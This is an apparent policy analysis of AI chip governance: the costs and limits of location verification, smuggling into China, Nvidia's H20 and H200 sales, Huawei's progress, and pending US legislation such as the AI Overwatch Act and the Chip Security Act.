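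CSET describes the cost of running location checks as "feasible but non-trivial". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A system with a central registry, secure servers in many countries and staff to investigate leads would cost more. But even $100 million a year, spread over the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, would be about $17 a chip, less than 0.05 percent of the price of a B300. The cost of running the checks therefore adds almost nothing to the governance burden, and the buyer's distrust probably adds much more.

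CSET expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but its larger concern is that they have significant shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked. One practical difficulty is that a chip can fail to reply for many reasons. Suppose BIS tracks 2 million exported chips, smugglers take 3 percent of them, and another 5 percent don't reply because they are broken, switched off or still in boxes. BIS would have to explain 160,000 missing replies, and only 60,000 of those chips would be in the wrong country. Waiting a few months would remove many of the innocent cases, but the smuggled chips would be working in China during that time.

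Location checks are also limited by their precision. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply that places a chip within 500 kilometres of the city does not show that the chip is still in Vietnam. Closer servers and faster replies would narrow the area, though probably not enough to confirm the country for every customer near a border.

A determined smuggler might also extract a chip's secret key and use another machine to answer location checks in its place. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. The method would need to work on millions of similar chips, as they age and change temperature, before BIS could rely on it.

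The checks would still have some use despite these problems. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure system would provide early signs of suspicious activity and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. That fits the Megaspeed case, in which the inspectors' strongest clue was that the company didn't want them to look. A large customer whose chips all stopped responding at once would attract the same suspicion without a visit. BIS would still need a foreign government's help to recover the chips or punish the people who moved them.

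### A circular problem

Smuggling lets some buyers refuse governance features, which are one of the main ways to reduce smuggling. A seller therefore has the least leverage before the features are in place, when it needs buyers to accept them.

A buyer who can get smuggled chips at a 50 percent premium would accept a burden of at most 33 percent. If location checks were common enough that 30 percent of smuggled shipments failed, and smugglers raised their prices to cover the losses, r would rise from 1.5 to about 2.1 and the largest acceptable burden to 53 percent. A set of features with a burden of 40 percent would fail in the first situation and succeed in the second. Either situation could sustain itself, because buyers who refuse governed chips keep the grey market open and buyers who accept them help to close it.

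This circular problem is probably easy to avoid for location verification alone. An honest buyer loses little by revealing which country its chips are in, almost certainly less than a third of their value, whereas operating licences could easily cause a loss larger than a third. This is a reason to introduce location checks first and consider stronger features once smuggling has become more expensive, although buyers who expect stronger features to follow may resist from the start.

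The US government could also require the features on every exported chip, as the Chip Security Act would, instead of waiting for buyers to agree. Smugglers would then turn to chips sold before the requirement. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate are about 1.5 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will have sold by the end of 2026, so smugglers could draw on the older stock for years. Firmware updates could add checks to some of these chips, but owners of chips already in China wouldn't have to install them.

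The performance lead would start to matter again once every new chip carried governance features, because the fastest chips without them would then be slower than the newest ones. If Feynman were the first generation to carry the features on every unit, the fastest Nvidia chip without them would be a Rubin Ultra, with about half of Feynman's estimated speed. A buyer in China who wanted the newest chip would have to smuggle one that reports its location.

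## How sales, bans and refusals change the lead

Chinese companies can also legally get Nvidia chips without governance features if Washington licenses the sale and Beijing lets the chips in. Either government's decision can change a Chinese buyer's best alternative to governed chips within days, even though the hardware stays the same. Both governments have changed their minds since April 2025, first over the H20 and then over the H200.

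### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits that BIS set in 2023. It is a weakened H200 with little arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in practice banned those sales. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

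The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July the Trump administration promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

At the end of July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegations, and its security chief published a post headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nobody has shown publicly that the H20 had either function. But Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, so Chinese officials had reason to think American lawmakers wanted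 at least location tracking.

In August, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop making it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

### The H200 in 2026

On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire writes that it did so partly out of concern about Huawei becoming a serious competitor. BIS set the licensing conditions in January. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the United States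 on their way from Taiwan.

This time the delay came from the Chinese side. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter China. The first chips arrived in the quarter to 26 July and brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether sales would resume.

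| Quarter ending | Chip | Nvidia's legal sales to China | Share of its data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| October 2025 | H20 | about $0.05 billion | 0.1% |
| July 2026 | H200 | under $0.9 billion | under 1% |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. That fits a Reuters report, cited by AsiaOne, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

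Reuters also reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia's reported H200 sales to China total at most $3.3 billion, or only $5,500 for each stored chip, so it has probably not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales. Together, the stored chips could do about two-thirds as much arithmetic as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

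### Why Beijing would refuse a faster chip

McGuire calls Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped them, so he thinks Beijing was either holding out for something better or did not realise how few chips China could make. He finds the first far more likely.

Later events partly fit this view. About four months after Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20, Washington offered the much stronger H200. But the administration had its own reasons for the offer, and Beijing then kept out most of the H200s too. If Beijing is still bargaining, it must want something from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia designed a weakened Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, which President Trump declined to approve. It would be little improvement for companies that mainly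 run models, because the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

McGuire's two options leave out industrial policy. Beijing may know exactly how short of chips its companies are and accept the shortage to guarantee customers for Huawei. The way it rationed H200s suggests this. A cluster of 10,000 H200s is enough for serious training, which Ascends do worst, but far too small to serve hundreds of millions of users, which Ascends can do reasonably well. Beijing seems to have let in roughly what its leading companies needed for the work that Huawei's chips couldn't do.

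Fear of hidden functions explains this pattern less well. A government that believed H200s could shut down on command would probably not let its biggest internet companies depend on them. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips also run in China, apparently without much interference. Officials could still fear hidden functions in government and military systems, where they most wanted companies to avoid the H20.

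The next year may help show which of these explanations is right. Congress is close to barring sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which would leave Beijing little to hold out for. If Beijing then admits the 600,000 H200s, it was probably bargaining, but if it still keeps them out, it was more likely protecting Huawei.

The buyer's government can overrule the buyer. The burden formula describes how a company compares two chips, and by that formula the approved companies had good reason to buy H200s even with the tariff. Beijing also cares about Huawei's sales and about who could cut China off later. According to ServerNews, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Chinese people would not accept a future in which outsiders decide whether China gets certain products. An operating licence would give outsiders that power over chips already in use.

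The H20 case is also discouraging for sellers of governed chips because Nvidia had to defend itself against suspicions about features it said did not exist. Beijing would probably scrutinise a chip with a real location check at least as closely, though other governments might worry less about a documented check that outside engineers can examine than about a rumour.

Friendly governments have similar worries. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of US control through its embedded software. The fighter's high cost also explains some of the hesitation. CSIS expects chipmakers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to benefit if buyers become wary of American chips. For the most demanding customers, that seems a long way off, because companies in those countries don't yet sell a close rival to the B300 in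 large numbers.

### Market shares in China

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent since the start of the Biden administration. By October he said it was zero. He was lobbying against the export controls, so he had a reason to stress the losses, and his figures left out smuggled chips.

Xu said in September 2026 that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. He conceded that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to get, and ServerNews reports no numbers behind the claim. A rough estimate for 2026 supports him, assuming that Huawei sells all the Ascends it makes to Chinese buyers, that licensed H200s cost $30,000 each, and that smugglers deliver about half as much computing power that year as Epoch AI thinks they had delivered in total by the end of 2025.

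| Source of computing power, 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share | Share if Beijing admitted the stored H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | 58% | 42% |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 13% | 9% |
| Nvidia, licensed | 110,000 | 7% | 33% |
| Nvidia, smuggled | 330,000 | 22% | 16% |

Huawei's lead over Nvidia's licensed sales is so large that errors in these figures are unlikely to reverse it. The last column is a better guide to what customers want. If customs released the stored H200s, Nvidia's chips would provide 49 percent of the year's new computing power and Huawei's 42 percent. Huawei is ahead because of what the two governments allow, so its sales are weak evidence of which chips companies would choose.

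Xu said that Ascend chips were less powerful than imported chips but that their supply was guaranteed.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and parts of the administration argue that legal sales protect the lead. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that this contributed to the pressure against the H20.

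The argument is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will probably buy its next chips too, because switching takes time and money. H200 sales would also take revenue from Huawei, leaving it with less to spend on research and fewer customers to find faults in its software, so its Ascend chips would improve more slowly.

The best evidence for the first part is the progress that Huawei's software, CANN, has made since early 2025 in running DeepSeek's new models. According to ServerNews, engineers at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, say that the software barrier fell over the 18 months to October 2026 and that leading AI developers care less about CUDA than they did two years ago. Those 18 months began around the time of the H20 ban, when Chinese officials started pressing companies to use domestic chips. Huawei benefits if people believe that CUDA no longer matters, but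 the DeepSeek releases are independent evidence that CANN improved.

The claim that sales would starve Huawei is weaker, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. If China's demand in 2026 is between 4.6 and 5.8 million H100-equivalents, as Nvidia's old share of revenue suggests, even 3 million H200s would leave 1.6 to 2.8 million unmet, which is two to three times Huawei's output. If demand is half as large, 3 million H200s would cover all of it, and Huawei would have to cut prices or lose customers. So the claim depends on the size of Chinese demand, which nobody has measured well.

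H200s might still hurt Huawei even if they didn't take away its customers. Huawei could not easily have raised the 950DT's price so sharply if buyers had had a ready supply of H200s, and lower prices would leave it less money for research. Beijing could make up the difference with subsidies, though. It could also keep the H200s out, as it did in 2026, which would defeat a strategy of keeping China dependent.

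### Three million H200s

McGuire argues that large sales would give the lead away. He supposes that Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, which in his model are about 9 percent and 3 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce in those years. He then compares these exports with what Huawei could make. The table converts his assumptions into H100-equivalents by TPP.

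| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, McGuire's median case | 0.7 million | 1.0 million |
| Huawei, McGuire's high case | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
| H200 exports he assumes | 3.0 million | 4.5 million |

Even in the high case, Huawei's yearly output would not reach the 3 million H200s sold in 2026 until 2028 or 2029. McGuire calls this a boost of at least two to three years. Epoch AI's later estimates of Huawei's output, 0.88 million in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028, make the boost look larger, since 3 million H200s would roughly match three years of Ascend production.

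He also calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000 in the first year. With that many, any of them could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which he puts at about 275,000 H200s and describes as the largest operating in December 2025.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 3 million figure is an assumption. Nvidia had delivered roughly 110,000 chips by late October, about 4 percent of that number, and even with the stored chips the total would be less than a quarter of it. McGuire was right that H200s would greatly increase China's computing power, but Beijing was less eager for them than he expected.

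His argument also assumes that Nvidia could make the chips without supplying less to other customers. Three million H200s need about 420 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for nearly 1.5 million B300s. If memory is the main limit on Nvidia's production, as it is on Huawei's, selling H200s to China would leave American companies with fewer of the chips they want most.

### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chips

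Critics often object that export controls push China to develop its own chips sooner. According to ServerNews, Beijing responded to the H20 ban with urgent measures to move companies onto domestic chips. CSIS says Beijing has also used the controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

But the policy is older than the controls on AI chips. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the United States restricted Nvidia's exports. American sanctions on Huawei also began in 2019, so the company was already under pressure before 2022. The later controls could have added to an effort that was already under way.

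A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Ascends and gives Huawei more users, whereas controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory reduce how many Ascends Huawei can make. In 2026 memory limits Huawei's output, so extra demand mostly raises its prices. Denying China chips has therefore probably done much more to speed up software development and the switch to Ascends than to increase the number of Ascends.

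Events since January 2026 are a weak test of whether denying China American chips drives Huawei's progress. If it does, allowing H200 sales should have slowed Huawei. In September, however, Huawei brought forward the launch of its 960DT by nine months, and DeepSeek published more of its software for Ascends. The test is weak because Beijing was keeping most H200s out during that time, so Huawei's home market was almost as protected as under an American ban. There have been no large legal sales since April 2025, so how Huawei would now fare against them is unknown.

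### A ban and an offer use the same lead

Bans and inducements both depend on the performance lead, because a ban denies a buyer a better chip and an inducement offers it one. Washington therefore cannot use the lead to hold a country back and also to win its agreement to governance features, unless it makes the ban conditional and sells the chip only if the buyer accepts the features. With an unconditional ban, Washington has nothing to offer, and with an unconditional sale, the buyer has no reason to accept any features.

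The US government has so far used the lead to get things other than chip governance. It allowed H20 sales in return for progress on rare earth magnets and 15 percent of the revenue, and it charged a 25 percent tariff on the H200. To a buyer, that tariff, if passed on in full, is equivalent to a 20 percent governance burden, because a dollar buys 80 cents' worth of chip. Washington could instead have asked for location verification, which would probably have cost an honest buyer much less.

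An ungoverned H200 also gives buyers a better alternative to a governed chip. The table applies the burden formula to a Chinese company choosing between a governed B300 at $40,000, if Washington offered one, and an ungoverned chip. The assumed prices are $32,000 for a 950DT, after Huawei's price rise, and $30,000 for an H200, before tariff.

| Ungoverned alternative | Largest burden, memory bandwidth | Largest burden, arithmetic |
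|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 38% | 81% |
| H200 without tariff | 20% | 80% |
| H200 with a 25% tariff passed on | 36% | 84% |

Selling H200s without a tariff would nearly halve the burden that a buyer doing bandwidth-limited work would accept. It would hardly affect a buyer that needs arithmetic speed, because the H200 costs about as much per operation as the Ascend. The tariff restores most of the lost leverage, which suggests that the price of an ungoverned chip matters as much as the decision to sell it. Quantity matters too, because a company that had all the H200s it needed might not want a governed B300 at all. The table accounts for the shortage of Ascends only through their price.

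Selling chips to China can also weaken offers of governed chips to other countries. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran any large AI data centre abroad. He expects that with enough H200s at home, China could export Ascends or build subsidised data centres abroad with American chips. A Southeast Asian government considering governed chips would then have a cheaper ungoverned option.

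Frequent policy changes also make chips with operating licences less attractive. Between April and December 2025, Washington banned one chip, allowed it again and approved a much stronger one. If a buyer thinks there is a one in five chance each year, after the first, that Washington will stop renewing a chip's licence, it can expect only about 67 percent of the use it paid for over five years. That is a burden of 33 percent before any other drawback. Location verification doesn't have this problem, because a change of policy would not stop a chip that only reports where it is.

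### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is close to settling part of this by law. Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lawmakers also moved to add two related measures, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and China has objected to all three (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

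According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. The act would also cover Chinese companies that use chips remotely in foreign data centres. To limit Huawei's ability to narrow the lead, the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

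Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes his approval as the last that congressional leaders needed to include the three bills in the defence bill. They had not released the final text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. With White House backing, Nvidia had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill. Banks told Huang at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

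If the Overwatch Act passes, it will rule out selling governed Blackwell chips to China until at least mid-2028. Burga would welcome that because he opposes any such bargain, while Aarne, Fist and Withers would lose an option they wanted to keep open. Waiting will also make the offer less attractive, because Huawei's 960DT should be on sale by then and may move data faster than a B300. Washington would have to offer something newer to get the same concessions.

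The Act would also leave little room for governed chips in China. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips on any terms, and they might still get H200s without governance features, case by case. Mollman reports Scott's view that the "door must be slammed shut" on American chips going to China, so Congress may use its 30-day window to stop the H200s too. That would leave Chinese companies with worse alternatives to governed chips, but they would still have no governed chips to buy.

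The Act could help in countries the ban doesn't cover, because Nvidia would have no reason to set aside Blackwell chips for China and Chinese companies would have fewer American chips to put in data centres abroad. Nvidia is already attaching a condition to sales in those countries. According to Faisal, it said on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software that can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia is offering them nothing in return except continued access to its products. If most of those companies agree, it will be the best evidence so far that the lead is large enough to make buyers outside China accept tracking.

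## How long governance features take, and how long the lead lasts

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional monitoring tool, and about a year later it told some customers they had to use it. Features that a determined owner cannot defeat will take much longer, and might not reach most chips until 2032 or later. Forecasts of Nvidia's lead over Huawei extend only to about 2030.

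### The window argument

Ansari gives the most explicit case for hurrying. A government can require governance features in every advanced chip only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all of those chips. Chipmaking is starting to spread, which would give buyers other suppliers. The features are also becoming less effective because developers need less computing power each year to train a model to a given standard and are learning to train models on chips that are far apart. Ansari expects the window to close in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Both years are scenarios rather than results from a model of chip production, so they could easily be wrong by several years.

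The features that governments would want most are the furthest from ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records, power monitoring and physical inspections work today. The mechanisms that would let rival governments check each other's compliance with a treaty all need years of research: on-chip counters that an owner can't tamper with, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

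Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts that governance features need. It can count its own operations, and it holds secret keys that Nvidia builds in at the factory. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. The H100's protected computing mode also works on only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

The trends threaten different features. In 2023 BIS suggested limiting how fast a group of chips could exchange data with anything outside it. Startups have since trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than MiniMax's M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, but a bandwidth limit would do little if the method worked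 at that scale. More efficient training would weaken features that count computation, because a limit set this year would catch fewer capable models next year. Neither trend affects location checks much.

### Dates for the strongest features

In January 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers of CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequately secured features in 18 months to four years. Their design has a hardened security module that stops the chip from working unless its firmware is up to date and it has a valid operating licence where the rules require one. According to Ansari, they allowed another four years for chips with such features to become widespread enough. The table applies these estimates to different starting dates.

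| Work starts | Features ready | Features widespread |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | mid-2025 to January 2028 | mid-2029 to January 2032 |
| December 2026 | mid-2028 to end of 2030 | mid-2032 to end of 2034 |
| December 2028 | mid-2030 to end of 2032 | mid-2034 to end of 2036 |

If work starts now, the fastest schedule finishes just as Ansari's pessimistic window closes, and the slowest finishes about a year or two before the optimistic window closes. Waiting two more years would use up that margin.

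The estimate in the second row may be slightly too late, because it assumes that chip firms have made no progress since 2024. It could also be too early, because engineers finish designing a chip well before it goes on sale. A security module ready in mid-2028 would probably miss Rubin Ultra and Feynman, which Epoch AI expects that year, and first appear in the generation after Feynman.

Whether the features need four years to spread depends on their purpose. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing by a factor of about 2.1, then after two years chips with the features would make up 77 percent of all computing power ever sold, and after four years 95 percent. A government fighting smuggling gets much of the benefit as soon as the newest generation has the features, because the only chips smugglers can then offer without them are older. A treaty that has to rule out secret training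 runs needs almost complete coverage. If the features were introduced in 2029, the world would already have about 192 million H100-equivalents without them, more than 11,000 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.

Buyers decide again with each purchase, so a seller that relies on inducements needs to keep its lead for as long as the features take to spread. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, which covers the start of that period but not the end. The forecasts stop in 2030 because the companies' roadmaps do, so they don't imply that the lead will end then.

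A rough calculation suggests how soon Nvidia's lead could disappear. It assumes that Huawei doubles the arithmetic speed of its best chip every year, as it plans, and that Nvidia's speeds keep growing at the rate implied by Rubin's 35 quadrillion operations a second at the end of 2026 and an estimated 80 quadrillion for Feynman at the end of 2028. Nvidia's lead would then shrink from ten times at the end of 2028 to just under four times by mid-2032, and disappear in early 2037. If Ascends cost half as much as Nvidia's chips, they would match them in arithmetic per dollar in late 2034, shortly before governance features started now would be widespread on the slowest schedule. If Feynman slipped by a year and Nvidia's speeds grew correspondingly more slowly, the lead would disappear in late 2033, and Ascends at half the price would match Nvidia's chips in arithmetic per dollar by early 2032.

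Both cases are optimistic about Huawei, which would have to keep doubling the speed of its chips on manufacturing processes that Epoch AI expects to stay at about the 5-nanometre class for the rest of the decade. The estimate for Feynman is also crude. Ansari's pessimistic date of 2032 is possible for the lead per dollar, but would probably require both a delay at Nvidia and steady progress at Huawei.

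### Location checks are already arriving

Software checks of a chip's location take far less time to develop because they need no new hardware. Ansari rates them "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research, and reports an estimate that several dozen trusted servers around the world would be enough to time the chips' replies. Checks that resist tampering by the chip's owner take longer to develop.

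Fleet Intelligence, the first large trial, began as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products.

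Nvidia announced the requirement for foreign chip-rental companies on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia had had the tool for a year but made it compulsory only when Congress was asking about smuggling, so the timing seems to have depended more on political pressure than on engineering time.

Representative Bill Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia also suggests this. Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives responded to the tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. As a co-sponsor, Foster has a reason to describe the bill as practical, but Nvidia's new requirement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

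The requirement would have covered a company like Megaspeed, but it might not have detected a diversion quickly, because a chip can't report its location while it is still in its box. The requirement also doesn't apply to manufacturers, universities or governments that buy chips for their own use, so smugglers could find it easier to get chips through those customers or the dealers who sell to them.

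### The Chip Security Act's deadlines

Congress could use the defence bill to extend location checks to nearly all exported AI chips. Congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text by 4 December 2026, so the best available guide is the amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The table assumes that the president signs the bill at the end of December with the amendment's deadlines unchanged.

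| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | late July 2027 |
| Draft rule | 270 days | late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with a mechanism required for exported chips | 1 year | end of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | end of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required after the first assessment | 4 years | end of 2030 |
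| Stronger mechanisms required after the last assessment | 7 years | end of 2033 |

Even the first requirement might not put a feature in any chip, because the Commerce Department can choose among pings, periodic inspections and attestations, in which a reliable company states that it can account for all its chips. The department can also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a data centre in Germany might only have to certify its inventory, while one in Malaysia might have to answer pings.

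The deadlines have lengthened since Senator Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, extends the first requirement's deadline from 180 days to one year. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer and says the post is not deeply researched, notes that the assessment of stronger mechanisms also moved from one year after enactment to two. The original bill would have obliged the department to require any stronger mechanism it judged appropriate, but the later text only permits it to. Rehman suspects industry pressure. All the dates are upper limits, so the department could act much sooner.

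Rehman also objects that the inspections are "periodic" rather than random, which would give a company time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at short notice for this reason.

The June text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a block that stops a chip working outside a set area, or any location check that needs physical changes to the chip. It also exempts chips in the United States. The Act would probably speed up location checks without doing much for the hardened features that need the most time. Foster plans a separate bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a licence check before a chip could connect. Ansari warns that laws requiring technology that doesn't exist yet can't be enforced and damage the regulator's credibility, and Foster's bill could run into this problem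 if Congress sets a short deadline.

Two provisions concern the performance lead. One would have the department include in its reports to Congress any recommendations for loosening export controls on countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. Looser controls would be the inducement to adopt the mechanisms, but the department could choose to recommend nothing. The other provision makes the department compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and allows it to waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

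The waiver is hard to use. The department would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. It would also have to find that the mechanisms were also inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rules. A fast Ascend that few foreigners could buy would therefore not be enough. Huawei's production, at about 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, is well short of any obvious threshold. But if Huawei became a large exporter, the department could drop the features to help Nvidia compete, and buyers who expected this would have a reason to wait.

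### Whether the lead is really shrinking

The simplest objection to hurrying is that the lead isn't shrinking on most measures. Huawei is still about four years behind, and Epoch AI expects its output to fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 4 percent in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028.

Huawei's output could stay small relative to Nvidia's after that. Under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia's output kept growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, it would reach about 440 million, and Huawei's output would be 3 to 4 percent of that, about the same as now. The concentration that Ansari's argument relies on would start to break down only if Huawei's output reached 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's, enough to make Huawei a serious alternative. That would happen by 2030 only if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028.

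This is a good answer to the claim that *all* leverage will disappear by 2030, but leverage will last longer over some buyers than others. A frontier developer will probably still want the best Western chips in 2034, while a hospital group with a fixed workload could be satisfied with a Huawei Ascend chip in 2027. Leverage over buyers like the hospital group is already shrinking, and governance features that arrive in the 2030s will come too late to be part of a bargain with them.

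The lead can also change much faster than the technology does. If Huawei reversed the 950DT's 2026 price rise, returning the chip to about $20,000, the largest burden for work limited by memory bandwidth would drop from 38 percent to zero. The US government could have a similar effect by licensing a new chip for sale without conditions. Either decision could undermine a plan that needs four years of steady leverage, whereas a location check can be in place before the next such decision.

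Waiting also adds to the stock of chips without governance features, which would roughly double in 2027 alone. Because this is true even if Huawei never improves, it is a better reason to start early than any forecast about Huawei. It is also a reason to put simple features on chips now instead of waiting for the strongest ones.

### The risk of shipping weak features

Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips and export policy, has cautioned that early governance features with poor security could do harm. The danger is greatest for features that can disable a chip. An attacker who found the key or a flaw in the licence check could use the feature to shut down data centres that a hospital or a bank relied on.

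Past attacks on security hardware give reason to worry. Intel designed SGX, a protected area in its processors, to keep secrets, but it suffered a series of attacks, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Ansari notes that some of the cryptography in such systems is built into the hardware, so an owner has to replace the chip if that cryptography becomes insecure. An AI chip may run for five years or more, which gives attackers a long time to find a fault that the manufacturer can't repair.

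The Clipper chip had a different kind of flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that gave the government access, so they could keep the strong encryption and lock the government out. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, describes something closer to the reverse, a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the government's back door. The failure Blaze found is more relevant to governed chips, because a buyer could accept the governance features to get the better chip and then quietly disable them.

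How much harm that does depends on what the government gave up in return. Suppose BIS allows 100,000 extra B300s into a country with a high smuggling risk because it expects location checks to reveal any diversion. If smugglers then learn to fake the replies, they could take chips equivalent to about 340,000 H100s, half of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. If BIS had added the same checks without allowing extra sales, their failure would have done little harm beyond giving it a false sense of security.

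This creates a conflict inside the inducement strategy. The offer attracts buyers because it gives them chips they couldn't otherwise get, but those sales also do the most harm if a feature fails. A cautious government would therefore start with small concessions, such as faster licences for low-risk customers, and could expand them as the features withstood attacks. Aarne, Fist and Withers recommended something similar, with public prizes for finding faults and licences that depend on a chip's security and destination.

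Early features don't have to resist every attacker. Ansari divides attackers into companies trying to avoid costs, well-funded non-government groups, and governments with specialist chip laboratories. Existing methods such as signed firmware could stop most attacks by companies. A government laboratory could extract the key from a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. It would do better to insert a back door while the chip was being designed or made.

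To guard against the most capable attackers, Ansari recommends combining inspections with tamper-evident hardware, which reveals that someone has opened or altered a chip. That is a lower standard than tamper-proof hardware and would probably be ready sooner. It works only where inspectors can visit, so it would suit a data centre in Malaysia if the government there cooperates, but would be of little use for chips smuggled into China.

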